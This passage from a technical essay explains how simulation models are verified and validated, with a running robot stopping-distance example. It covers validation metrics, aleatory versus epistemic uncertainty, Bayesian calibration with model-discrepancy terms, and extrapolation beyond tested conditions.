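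Jebeile and Ardourel put more weight on formal methods. Their main example is ADCIRC, a nonlinear model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study hurricane storm surges on a mesh of about 1.2 million elements. Baugh and Altuntas used a program called Alloy to check properties of such meshes, including the rule that decides when a dry triangle becomes wet. Alloy examines every case up to a size that the user sets. For one property, the check took under a minute on a laptop and found no counterexample. This kind of verification needs no measurements of the sea and can rule out certain faults in the mesh and its logic. But it doesn't show how far the computed water level is from the true solution, and Winsberg doubts that anyone can show this. In a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with simulations, 21.2% reported using formal methods for verification, compared with 35.8% who relied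 on systematic trial and error. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that only some fields can currently separate verification from validation.

Even Roache, who insists on the distinction between verification and validation, admits borderline cases. When a simplified flow code agrees with a fuller one and both have already been verified, he suggests calling the agreement "justification" of the simplification. The codes didn't need the comparison for verification, and it isn't validation because nobody has done an experiment.

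In the talk *On Right Solutions and Right Equations* (2019), Claus Beisbart distinguishes a climate simulation from its conceptual model and argues that scientists may validate either. The distinction makes Winsberg's claim less damaging. If the engineer tests the program with steps of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², she may report how well that combination predicts stops from 2 m/s, even if she has never measured its numerical error. To draw conclusions about the equation or the brakes, she has to separate the numerical error from the rest of the error. Her report applies only to the program as she tested it, so a colleague who shortens the steps to make it more accurate will have to test it again.

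## Measuring agreement between predictions and experiments

To report how well her program predicts, the engineer needs measurements that test it fairly and a way to express the disagreement as a number. Many researchers leave out the number. Terry, Greenwald and colleagues (2008), in *Validation in Fusion Research*, complained that people in their field compared a simulation with an experiment and declared the agreement "reasonable" or not. They knew of no fusion work that met other fields' requirements for validation. A validation metric is a formula that measures the disagreement between predictions and measurements, accounting for uncertainty in both.

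### What makes an experiment a validation experiment

A validation experiment is meant to test a model, whereas most experiments are meant to discover something or improve a product. The experimenters therefore have to measure every input the model needs, including the conditions at its boundaries. For the robot, they would record the speed at which the brake engages, the load and the state of the floor. If they noted only that the robot braked "from about 2 m/s", the engineer could explain away a stop of 0.55 m, which contradicts her prediction of 0.50 m, by saying that the robot was really moving at 2.1 m/s, the speed at which her equation gives 0.55 m.

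*Quantitative model validation techniques* (Ling and Mahadevan, 2012) calls an experiment fully characterised if the experimenters measured every input and reported each as a single value. In a partially characterised experiment, some inputs are missing or known only as ranges. The modeller must assume a probability distribution for those inputs and carry it through the model, which widens the range of predictions and weakens the test.

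The modellers should also predict the result before they see it. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the model until it matches the experiment, as Oreskes and colleagues suspected hydrologists of doing. Oberkampf and Trucano want experimenters and modellers to design the experiment together but obtain their results independently. In practice, the modellers receive the measured inputs and submit a prediction before learning the outcome.

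A complicated system needs tests at several levels. Oberkampf and Trucano describe four, from simple "unit problems" through benchmark cases and subsystems to the complete system. The engineer might press a brake pad against a spinning disc, drag a tyre across a floor sample, stop an unloaded chassis, and finally stop the whole robot with its load. On the test bench she can measure nearly everything and repeat tests cheaply, but she will miss how the parts affect each other. Tests of the whole robot include those effects, but they cost more and leave more inputs unmeasured, and an error in the brake model can cancel one in the tyre model.

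The test results should also depend on the model's parameters in much the same way as the prediction they are meant to support. Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, choose the experiment in which the model's output responds to its parameters most like the quantity of interest does. In the rival model whose brake engages 0.1 s late, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.05 m before the brake engages and less than 0.02 m afterwards, so its stopping distance depends mostly on the delay. At 4 m/s it travels 0.4 m before and 1.2 m afterwards, so the distance depends mostly on the deceleration. Slow stops would therefore be a poor test of a model meant to predict fast ones.

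Experimenters also have to choose what to measure, and some quantities agree with almost any model. Terry and colleagues give the example of the spectrum of plasma turbulence, which describes how the strength of the fluctuations varies with their size. A fairly simple theory matched measured spectra in 1976, as did a more sophisticated theory a decade later and a far more advanced code in 2006. Yet the second theory did not match other features of the same turbulence. In another comparison, a code agreed better with the measured flux than with the density fluctuations that contribute to it, presumably because errors partly cancelled. Terry and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several quantities, including the more basic ones. Stopping distance, like the flux, combines more basic quantities. A record of the robot's speed at every moment would reveal a delayed brake in a single run.

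### Hypothesis tests and Bayes factors

Suppose the engineer takes the robot to a new hall with a dry floor. She predicts that it will stop in 0.50 m from 2 m/s. The experimenters then measure stopping distances of 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64 m, which average 0.58 m.

A classical hypothesis test starts by assuming that the model is right, in the sense that the true average equals the prediction S. If n measurements have an average D and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

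t = (D − S) / (s / √n)

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the assumption holds. Analysts commonly reject the model when it is below 5%. The five stops give a t of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 2%, so the test rejects the model.

With little data, such a test rarely rejects a model. If the experimenters had made only two stops, of 0.55 and 0.61 m, the average would still be 0.58 m, but the p-value would be 23% and the test would not reject the model. An engineer who wanted her model to pass could therefore run fewer experiments. Conversely, Ling and Mahadevan point out that almost no such hypothesis is exactly true, so a large enough sample will lead to rejection. A thousand stops averaging 0.505 m, with the same scatter as the original five, would give a p-value of about 0.1%, even though an error of 5 mm makes no difference to the robot's safety.

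Bayesian tests compare two hypotheses. The Bayes factor is

B = Pr(data | model is right) / Pr(data | alternative is right)

If the Bayes factor B is 4, the data are four times as probable under the model as under the alternative. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the model a probability of B/(1 + B), or 80%. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (Mohammadi, 2021) repeats a scale devised by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a factor below 3 is barely worth mentioning, 10 to 100 is strong evidence and more than 100 is decisive.

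The Bayes factor depends on the alternative hypothesis, and often there is no rival model to provide one. Analysts may then assume that the true value could lie anywhere in some range with equal probability. Doubling the width of the range halves the probability density of each value in it, so for a single measurement well inside the range, the Bayes factor in the model's favour doubles even though neither the model nor the data have changed. Ling and Mahadevan also describe a version that tests whether the model's error lies within a stated interval instead of whether it is exactly zero. This avoids rejecting a model over an error of 5 mm, but somebody has to choose the interval.

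### Comparing the error with its uncertainty

Mechanical engineers more often try to estimate how wrong the model is. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, begins with the comparison error, the simulated value minus the measured one:

E = S − D

The chair of the committee that wrote it, Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, breaks this error into parts. The simulated value differs from the truth because of wrong assumptions in the model, wrong inputs and numerical error. The measured value differs from the truth because of experimental error. When the engineer subtracts one from the other, the unknown true value drops out:

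E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

She wants to know δ_model, the error due to the model's assumptions. She knows E exactly but can only estimate how large the other three errors are likely to be. If they are independent, their combined size is the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Each u is a standard uncertainty, an estimate of the standard deviation of that error. Suppose the time steps in the engineer's program contribute 0.01 m. The data contribute 0.02 m, mainly because five scattered stops determine the average only roughly. For the inputs, she knows the deceleration to within 0.3 m/s², which changes the predicted distance by 0.0375 m, and the speed to within 0.03 m/s, which changes it by 0.015 m. Combining these two in the same way gives about 0.04 m. Then

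E = 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08 m

u_val = √(0.01² + 0.04² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.046 m

The model error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val, or from −0.126 to −0.034 m. The whole range is negative, so the model appears to predict stops that are too short. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, this range of one standard uncertainty either side of E has only about a 68% chance of including the model error. For a 95% chance, the engineer has to double the uncertainty to 0.092 m. The range then runs from −0.172 to +0.012 m and includes zero, so she can no longer rule out that the model's assumptions are perfectly accurate.

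The result also depends on which inputs the engineer treats as uncertain. The 3rd Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), which used a simplified version of the method, called this choice somewhat arbitrary and let participants treat every parameter as fixed. If she does the same, u_input is zero and u_val falls to 0.022 m. Even doubling u_val then gives a range from −0.125 to −0.035 m, which excludes zero. But she is now testing a narrower claim, that the robot slows at exactly 4 m/s² from exactly 2 m/s, and any error in those two numbers counts as an error in the model.

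A pass/fail verdict shifts so easily that it is better to report the range. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that V&V 20 estimates the model error and does not treat validation as pass/fail.

### The area between two distributions

Comparing averages ignores the scatter of the stops. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, compare whole distributions. Let F(x) be the predicted probability that the robot stops within a distance x, and let S_n(x) be the fraction of the n measured stops that were no longer than x. The area metric is the area between the two curves:

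d = ∫ |F(x) − S_n(x)| dx

The engineer's prediction is a single number, so F jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.50 m. The measured curve rises by a fifth at each of the five stops. In this case, the area is the average distance between the stops and the prediction:

d = (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.11 + 0.14) / 5 = 0.08 m

This area equals the size of E because every stop was longer than the prediction. If she had predicted 0.58 m, E would have been zero, but the area would still have been 0.036 m because no single number can reproduce the scatter in the stopping distances. She could reduce the area further only by predicting a distribution of distances.

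The metric has some practical advantages. It works with as little as one measurement, it is in the same units as the quantity itself, and two analysts with the same prediction and data will get the same answer. Ferson and colleagues also extend it to combine tests done under different conditions. They replace each measurement with its percentile in the model's predicted distribution for that test. If the predictions are good, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the area between their distribution and an even spread measures the disagreement. This pooled version has no physical units and needs a predicted distribution for every test, so the engineer's single number is not enough.

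### The probability of staying within a tolerance

Users may care less about the average error than about how often the error is too large. The reliability metric is the probability that the difference between measurement and prediction is smaller than a tolerance ε:

r = Pr(−ε < D − S < ε)

Here D stands for a single measurement instead of the average. With a tolerance of 0.1 m, three of the five stops (0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 m) are close enough to the prediction, so the engineer can estimate r as 60%. If she assumes that the distances follow a normal distribution with the measured average and scatter, she gets about 66%. Five stops are too few for either estimate to be reliable. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in five are compatible with any true rate from about 15% to 95%.

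The estimate also depends heavily on the tolerance; at 0.15 m, all five stops are close enough. Vanslette, Tohme and Youcef-Toumi (2019), in *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool*, show that the standard metrics are all special cases of one quantity, the probability that model and data agree under the user's definition of agreement. They warn that agreement under one metric does not generally imply agreement under another, and that analysts may be tempted to choose the metric that makes their model look best. The engineer can guard against this by choosing her metric and tolerance before the experimenters run the robot.

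### How poor data can make a model look better

If the experimenters measure less carefully, and the data uncertainty is 0.08 m instead of 0.02 m, the validation uncertainty rises to 0.09 m. The comparison error of 0.08 m is now smaller than the validation uncertainty, even before any doubling, and someone who treats that as a pass will accept the model. The organisers of the Lisbon workshop described a model error smaller than the validation uncertainty as within the "noise level".

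The area metric has the same weakness when the measurements are ranges. If the experimenters can read each distance only to within 0.1 m, the stop recorded as 0.52 m could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 0.62 m, and the prediction of 0.50 m might be exactly right. Ferson and colleagues count only the part of the mismatch that this imprecision cannot explain, so the area for the five stops falls from 0.08 to 0.01 m. A vague prediction also shrinks the area. If the engineer had predicted only that the robot would stop between 0.3 and 0.9 m, the area would have been zero.

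Ferson and colleagues argue that a model should not score worse because the experimenter's measurements were imprecise. They treat accuracy and precision as separate qualities and say that a useful prediction needs both. Their approach is reasonable as long as readers see both, but an area of 0.01 m reported without the 0.1 m reading error would mislead them.

Mohammadi describes a way to find out how much the noise limits a test. The analyst treats the measured data as a perfect model, adds random measurement errors to make many new data sets, and calculates how well the original data score against each. No real model can be expected to score better. If good and bad models all score close to this limit, the data are too noisy to tell them apart.

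### Comparing the metrics on the same problem

Ling and Mahadevan applied all these approaches except V&V 20 to tests of microscopic radio switches, in which gas damps the motion of a thin metal membrane. They had a fast approximate model of the damping for each of four gas pressures, and 35 measurements for each model.

No two tests had the same inputs, so the researchers could not estimate the scatter from repeated measurements. They instead used a z-test, which takes the scatter from the model's prediction, so a model that predicts a wide spread is harder to reject. At the 5% level, the test rejected 20 of the 35 predictions at the highest pressure and 10 of 35 at the lowest. The high-pressure model was the worst of the four by this test, but the low-pressure model was the worst by the area metric.

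The two metrics disagree because every measurement was below the low-pressure model's predicted average. The z-test evaluates each measurement separately and misses this pattern, but the pooled area metric detects it because the percentiles cluster in the lower half of the scale. The reliability metric can also detect it if the analyst requires the model to do well both just above and just below the prediction. When the researchers added this requirement, failures rose from 10 to 20 at the lowest pressure and from 20 to 25 at the highest.

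Other differences came only from the thresholds. With a threshold of 1, the Bayes factor for the whole predicted distribution rejected 15 predictions at the highest pressure and 5 at the lowest. When Ling and Mahadevan raised the threshold to 2.88, the Bayes factor rejected as many predictions as the z-test at every pressure. The z-test and the area metric agreed that the models for the two middle pressures were better than the other two. A user could have found the reliable models with either metric, but the two metrics would have given different answers about which model to repair first.

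In an earlier comparison at Sandia National Laboratories, several teams used the same heating data to estimate whether a device would meet a regulatory requirement. Hills, Dowding and Swiler report in *Thermal challenge problem* that every approach predicted failure, but the estimated probabilities of failure varied by a factor of ten. The teams used different metrics, but they also treated the material properties and uncertainty differently, so the metrics may explain only part of the variation.

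The newest metric in ASME's series of standards, from 2024, extends the V&V 20 method to many measurements at once, for example at several places or times. This helps because a model can be within the uncertainty at each of ten speeds and still predict too short a stop at all ten. The list of standards that ASME (2026) published in March also includes 2025 guides on managing a model over its lifetime and on choosing simulation software, and a 2026 worked example about an orthopaedic implant, but none of these introduces a new metric. An undated conference abstract, *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, describes a standard devoted to metrics as almost complete, but that standard is not on the March list. The abstract also expresses the hope of ending the use of the phrase "The data looks similar".

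### Choosing an acceptance threshold

None of these formulas determines how much disagreement is acceptable. The conventional 5% level in hypothesis tests limits how often analysts reject a correct model, but an engineer worried about collisions has more reason to fear accepting a wrong one. Bayesian tests can account for the harm each mistake would do. A threshold of 1 is right if both mistakes are equally harmful, correct decisions do no harm, and the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. If accepting a wrong model is twenty times as harmful as rejecting a correct one and the other conditions still hold, the threshold rises to 20.

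Ling and Mahadevan criticise the area metric because it isn't clear how to choose a threshold for it. The objection is strongest for the pooled version, since few people could say whether an area of 0.15 on a percentile scale is acceptable. In the original version, the area is 0.08 m, which the engineer can at least compare with the robot's 0.3 m margin. But the area is an average, so it can be small even if a rare stop is far too long.

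The reliability metric is easier to connect to a decision because the tolerance can be based on how the model will be used. The robot will hit the obstacle only if the model underestimates the stopping distance by more than the 0.3 m to spare. An overestimate might slow down the warehouse but would not cause a collision, so the tolerance only needs to limit underestimates. The engineer then has to decide how often the error may exceed the tolerance, which depends on how serious a collision would be.

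All five stops easily meet this requirement, since the worst is 0.14 m longer than predicted. But if she only counts successes, as with the 59 stops picked at random from the robot's ordinary work, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the robot exceeds the tolerance in fewer than about 45% of its stops. To claim a much lower rate from five stops, she has to assume something about the shape of the distribution, including the long stops she has never observed.

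## Aleatory, epistemic and model-form uncertainty

The engineer's five stops took place in one hall, but her company wants to sell the robot to many warehouses. Floors differ in grip, so the robot will brake harder on some than on others. She has tested too few floors to know even their average grip. The robot also may not slow at a constant rate, in which case her equation is wrong.

Engineers call the variation between floors aleatory uncertainty. They treat it as random, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The engineer's uncertainty about the average is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. Her doubt about the equation is also epistemic, but it has its own name, model-form uncertainty ("structural" uncertainty in climate science), because she could test a thousand floors and still be using the wrong equation.

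### Random or merely unknown

Even a coin flip may not be inherently random, though the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives it as the clearest example. Someone who measured the throw precisely enough could predict how the coin will land, and once it has landed under a hand, the only uncertainty left is ignorance of the result. Most people would give heads a probability of one half both before and after it lands.

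Fox and Ulkumen (2011) discuss the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether bin Laden was there was a fact that someone could have found out (epistemic uncertainty), while the raid's chance of success looks more like luck (aleatory uncertainty). They argue that the two forms of uncertainty are not mutually exclusive. Better intelligence about the guards, for example, would have changed the odds of success too.

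Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the distinction depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Chabridon (2020), in a lecture that cites their paper, calls the distinction more a matter of the analyst's choice than of nature. If the engineer fits a moisture sensor and lets the deceleration in her model depend on moisture, she can measure part of the variation she used to treat as random. The floors have not changed, but her model now has an extra coefficient to estimate.

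Earthquake forecasters face the same trade-off. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* defines aleatory variability as variability from effects the model leaves out. A simpler model therefore has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed one.

Whether an uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic can also depend on the user. A manufacturer can treat grip as aleatory because it varies between customers, but each customer has one floor with one grip, so their uncertainty is epistemic and lasts only until someone measures it. Even variation that everyone treats as random has to be learned from data. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) use the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records,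 so Li and colleagues regard any model of the randomness as epistemic.

Machine-learning researchers, who usually say "aleatoric", have recently objected that two categories are too few. *Rethinking aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty*, a 2025 conference paper, points out that researchers calculate "epistemic uncertainty" from several mathematical quantities. Two terms cannot cover everything researchers want to know: how uncertain a prediction is, how much more data would help, how accurate the model is and how scattered the data are.

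The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists conflicting definitions of the two terms. Suppose a perfectly repeatable robot always stops in exactly v²/8 metres, and someone fits a straight line to its stopping distances from speeds between 1 and 3 m/s. Even with unlimited data, the best line is about 8 cm too short at both ends of the range and 4 cm too long in the middle. These errors are aleatory if the term means the error that the best model of the chosen type still makes with infinite data. Another definition is the variance of the true outcome at each speed, which is zero for this robot. An engineer would attribute the errors to model form.

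This criticism is a good reason to state which quantity "aleatory" and "epistemic" refer to. It is weaker against Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who never claimed that the world itself contains two kinds of uncertainty.

### Carrying uncertainty through the model

Suppose that, across floors, the robot's deceleration is equally likely to take any value within 1 m/s² of a mean m, and the engineer knows only that m lies between 3.2 and 4.2 m/s². From 2 m/s, with 0.8 m to go, the robot needs at least 2.5 m/s². The decelerations run from m − 1 to m + 1, so the share of floors on which the robot hits the obstacle is

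P = (2.5 − (m − 1)) / 2 = (3.5 − m) / 2

if m is below 3.5, and zero otherwise. The share is 15% at the lowest possible mean. For any mean from 3.5 upwards, which covers 70% of the range, it is zero.

Few models allow such a formula, so analysts usually sample. If the engineer knew that m was 3.2, her program could draw 10,000 decelerations at random between 2.2 and 4.2, calculate a stopping distance from each and count those over 0.8 m, which would be about 1,500. To include her uncertainty about the mean, she could draw a new m before each deceleration, with every value between 3.2 and 4.2 equally likely. About 225 of the 10,000 stops would then be too long. But that count doesn't show how much of the risk comes from differences between floors and how much from her uncertainty about the mean.

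Nested sampling keeps aleatory and epistemic uncertainty apart. An outer loop draws a mean, and for each mean an inner loop draws thousands of floors and returns one failure rate. With 1,000 means, about 700 of the rates would be zero and the rest would range up to nearly 15%. But 1,000 means with 10,000 floors each require ten million runs, which is easy with the robot's equation but impractical with many simulators. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, says a single run can take anything from minutes to months.

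*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that analysts can also misread the results, particularly the upper and lower bounds on a probability. In the robot's case, 95% of the sampled failure rates would be below 12.5%. That figure comes from the decision to draw all means with equal probability, not from any test of a floor, so it is not a confidence limit, although it looks like one. The worst sampled rate can also mislead. If she drew only ten means, there would be an even chance that the lowest was above 3.27, in which case she would see no failure rate as high as 12%.

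A probability box avoids sampling the mean. For each distance, it gives the lowest and highest probability that the robot stops within that distance, over all the means the engineer considers possible. A higher mean always shortens the stopping distance, so the two extreme means give the edges of the box. If a model's output rose and then fell as the parameter increased, she would have to search the whole interval for the extremes.

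| Distance | Lowest chance of stopping within it | Highest chance | Average, if all means are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.6 m | 43% | 93% | 68% |
| 0.7 m | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| 0.8 m | 85% | 100% | 97.75% |

### One number or an interval

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they would go beyond the interval to a single probability. If the engineer has no grounds for favouring one mean over another, she should assign a 2.25% probability to a collision on the next floor. Suppose a better brake would cost $600 and a collision $20,000. The brake would save an average of $450 (2.25% of $20,000), which is less than its price, so she should leave it out. From the interval alone, she could conclude only that the average saving is between nothing and $3,000, which isn't enough to decide whether to fit the brake.

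Advocates of imprecise probability reply that she has no evidence for assuming equal chances. She could as reasonably treat every value between 0.48 and 0.63 m as equally likely for the stopping distance on a floor with the mean deceleration, and her answer would then be 2.8%. The change is small here, but nothing in her data favours either figure. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus among engineers that probability theory suits variation, while ignorance may need a method that doesn't confuse the two. It acknowledges that not everyone agrees on which method is best.

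The average risk can also fall as knowledge gets worse. If the engineer could say only that the mean was between 3.2 and 5.2, the average would halve to about 1.1%, while the interval would stay at 0 to 15%. Ferson, in *Public presentations by Scott Ferson*, warns of "false confidence", in which seemingly straightforward analyses, Bayesian or not, label dangerous situations as safe, and gives satellite collisions as the example. A Bayesian can answer that the risk should fall because the added range contains only better braking. That is right if the engineer has some reason to think the higher means are as likely as the others, but not if she widened the range because she had lost her test records.

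Averaging causes a different problem when the company sells to 1,000 warehouses. All the floors share the same unknown mean, so the errors don't average out. If the mean is 3.5 or more, there will be no floors on which the robot can't stop in time, and if it is 3.2, there will be about 150. The 2.25% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of about 22 such floors. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* suggests that analysts who want reliability to mean a long-run proportion of systems may need input distributions that capture only aleatory uncertainty.

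A careful Bayesian avoids this mistake by keeping the mean as a common unknown and reporting the whole spread of failure rates. The two camps then disagree only about whether her 70% probability of "no bad floors at all" is meaningful. The company can ignore this disagreement if its decision is the same at both ends of the interval, and can test more floors otherwise. If tests showed that the mean was at least 3.5, both methods would give a risk of zero.

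Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate takes a lot of work in a large study. A US committee on earthquake hazard made this separation fundamental to its method. The National Academies' review of that method, *Treatment of Uncertainty*, found that handling uncertainty would take much, if not most, of the effort in an analysis.

### Adding a term for the model's own error

All these figures assume that the robot stops in v²/(2a). O'Hagan complains that applied mathematicians have good tools for carrying input uncertainty through a model but take no account of errors in its structure. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), gave those errors a term of their own, and illustrated the method with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation O'Hagan later used, their equation is

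z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement made under conditions x, such as the robot's speed. The model's output η depends on parameters θ, such as the deceleration. The discrepancy δ is the difference between reality and the model's output when the parameters have their true values, and ε is measurement noise. Nobody knows δ, so Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which similar conditions usually have similar errors.

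The measurements depend only on the sum of η and δ. Suppose the robot has the delayed brake from the earlier example, which engages after 0.1 s and then slows the robot at 6.67 m/s². Its true stopping distance is 0.1v + 0.075v². The engineer can set the deceleration in her equation to 4 and add a discrepancy of 0.1v − 0.05v², or set it to 6.67 and add 0.1v. Both sums equal the true distance at every speed, so she cannot distinguish between them by measuring stopping distances, however many stops she records.

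The parameter θ is not identifiable, because any value of it will fit perfectly with a suitable δ (O'Hagan, 2015, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*). Additional knowledge can determine θ. If the engineer knows that her equation lacks only a delay, the discrepancy must be proportional to speed, and only a deceleration of 6.67 leaves a discrepancy of that form.

### The simple machine

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the consequences in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), using an imaginary machine whose true behaviour they had chosen. In the model, the machine turns an effort x into work βx. The true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction reduces the work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6. An analyst who doesn't know about the friction has to estimate β from noisy measurements.

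O'Hagan shows what happens when the analyst ignores the discrepancy and simply fits a straight line. Each estimate comes with its stated uncertainty:

| Measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
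| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate misses the true value by three times its stated uncertainty after 11 measurements and by more than six times after 91. One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value only by luck, since 60 more measurements move it away again. The estimate also depends on which efforts the analyst measures, because friction takes a larger share of the work at higher efforts.

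The estimate was no more accurate in a second example, an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools. The true initial heating rate was 10, but 91 measurements over the widest range of times gave 12.77 ± 0.19.

When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term with an average of zero, the stated uncertainty became much wider and no longer shrank misleadingly with more data, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) gives the estimate's average as 0.535 for 31 measurements, further from the true value than most of the straight-line estimates.

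Adding information about the friction improved the estimate. The researchers specified that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and that the discrepancy gets more negative as effort increases. This raised the average estimate to 0.641. Even without this information, the method predicted the machine's work well within the range of the data, since a prediction there needs only the sum of the two terms.

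Li and Xiong's method avoids the Gaussian process but still requires the analyst to assume a value for the average discrepancy in advance. It gives 0.574 if the analyst sets that average to zero over all efforts, and 0.629 if only over low efforts, where friction matters little. It gives exactly 0.650 with a constant that Li and Xiong calculated from the true answer, which no real analyst would have.

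*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simple model of blood pressure to data simulated from a fuller one. Without a discrepancy term, the error in the estimated resistance grew as the difference between the two models increased. When the term was added, the range of plausible values included the true value every time, though a range can do that just by being wide.

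Measuring several outputs that depend on the same parameter may narrow the range. In an example in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), the estimate was close to the true value, but according to the paper, the high correlation assumed may be optimistic. For the robot, a second output could be its recorded speed.

Analysts also have to recognize when they need a discrepancy term. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding one when the errors left after calibration follow a smooth pattern rather than scattering randomly. This test is sensible, but it can miss a discrepancy when data are scarce. O'Hagan observes that even for the simple machine, it takes a lot of data to reveal any curvature.

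### Widening the prediction instead

In Christopher Roy and William Oberkampf's framework, the analyst calculates a probability box, then moves both edges outwards by the area metric, which measures the model's disagreement with experiment. Roy and Oberkampf do not try to learn the discrepancy's shape. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues cite their framework for its thorough treatment of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.

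Suppose the experimenters directly measured the deceleration on several floors, and the engineer's predictions still disagreed with the measured stops by an area of 0.08 m. Any predicted stop longer than 0.72 m might now be a collision. If the mean is 3.2, 29% of floors have predicted stops that long, so the interval widens from 0–15% to 0–29%.

This method needs no prior distribution for the discrepancy. It also leaves the deceleration unchanged, so an adjusted parameter cannot mask a bad equation as it did in the simple machine. But it ignores the direction of the errors. If every measured stop was longer than predicted, the engineer has no reason to move the other edge towards shorter stops, and would do better to correct the model. Adding 0.08 m to every predicted distance raises the Bayesian's average risk from 2.25% to 8.3%, which changes it far more than switching between the two ways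 of representing uncertainty about the mean.

Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, describe a general form of this correction, in which they fit a curve to the differences between experiment and model and add it to the model's output. When there are few experiments, they pull the curve towards zero, because noise in the measurements could otherwise produce a large correction.

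The widened box may still not contain the truth, because the area is only an average. More testing would measure that average more precisely but would not improve the equation. A width of 0.08 m found at 2 m/s may also be far too small at 4 m/s, where the engineer's equation and the delayed brake differ by 0.4 m.

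## Predicting beyond the tested conditions

The company now wants a robot that travels at 4 m/s, but the engineer has never tested one above 3 m/s. The model's validation domain is the set of conditions in which she has compared it with measurements, and its application domain is the set of conditions in which the company will rely on its predictions. Predictions inside the validation domain are interpolations, and those outside it, such as any at 4 m/s, are extrapolations.

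### Inside or outside the tests

Interpolation is easy to tell from extrapolation when a model has one input, but harder when it has two. Suppose the engineer has tested the empty robot at speeds from 1 to 3 m/s, but has tested loads of up to 40 kg only at 1 m/s. A customer wants to carry 30 kg at 2.5 m/s. Both values are within the ranges she has tested, but the combination lies outside the triangle that her tests span on a graph of load against speed.

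With more inputs, the triangle becomes what mathematicians call a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the tested points:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The customer's point would need a weight of 0.75 on the fast, empty robot and 0.75 on the slow, loaded one, and those two alone add up to 1.5.

She would have to test all 2²⁰ corners, about a million cases, to enclose every combination of 20 inputs, so users of large models probably extrapolate in some respect most of the time. Predictions inside the hull can also be wrong. If the brake controller changes mode between 1.5 and 2 m/s, tests at 1 and 3 m/s may not reveal the change.

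Oberkampf and Trucano drew three possible relations between the validation domain and the application domain. If customers run the robot only at 2 m/s on dry floors, the validation domain contains the application domain, and the engineer can estimate the likely error directly from her tests. If they run it at 2 to 4 m/s, the domains overlap, and her tests cover only the slower half of that range. If a cold store uses the robot only on wet floors, the domains are separate.

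On its own, good agreement under the tested conditions gives her little evidence about other conditions. Another thousand stops at 2 m/s would not help her choose between her equation and the delayed-brake model, even though their predictions differ widely at 4 m/s.

### Reliable theory with doubtful parts

Engineers nevertheless design buildings and aircraft unlike any that exist, and most of them work. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) explain what justifies predictions about such new designs. They argue that most physical models combine a theory that nobody doubts in the situation at hand, such as the conservation of momentum, with less reliable "embedded models" of things like friction or the stiffness of a material. Modellers may extrapolate with the whole model as long as they use each embedded model only within its tested range.

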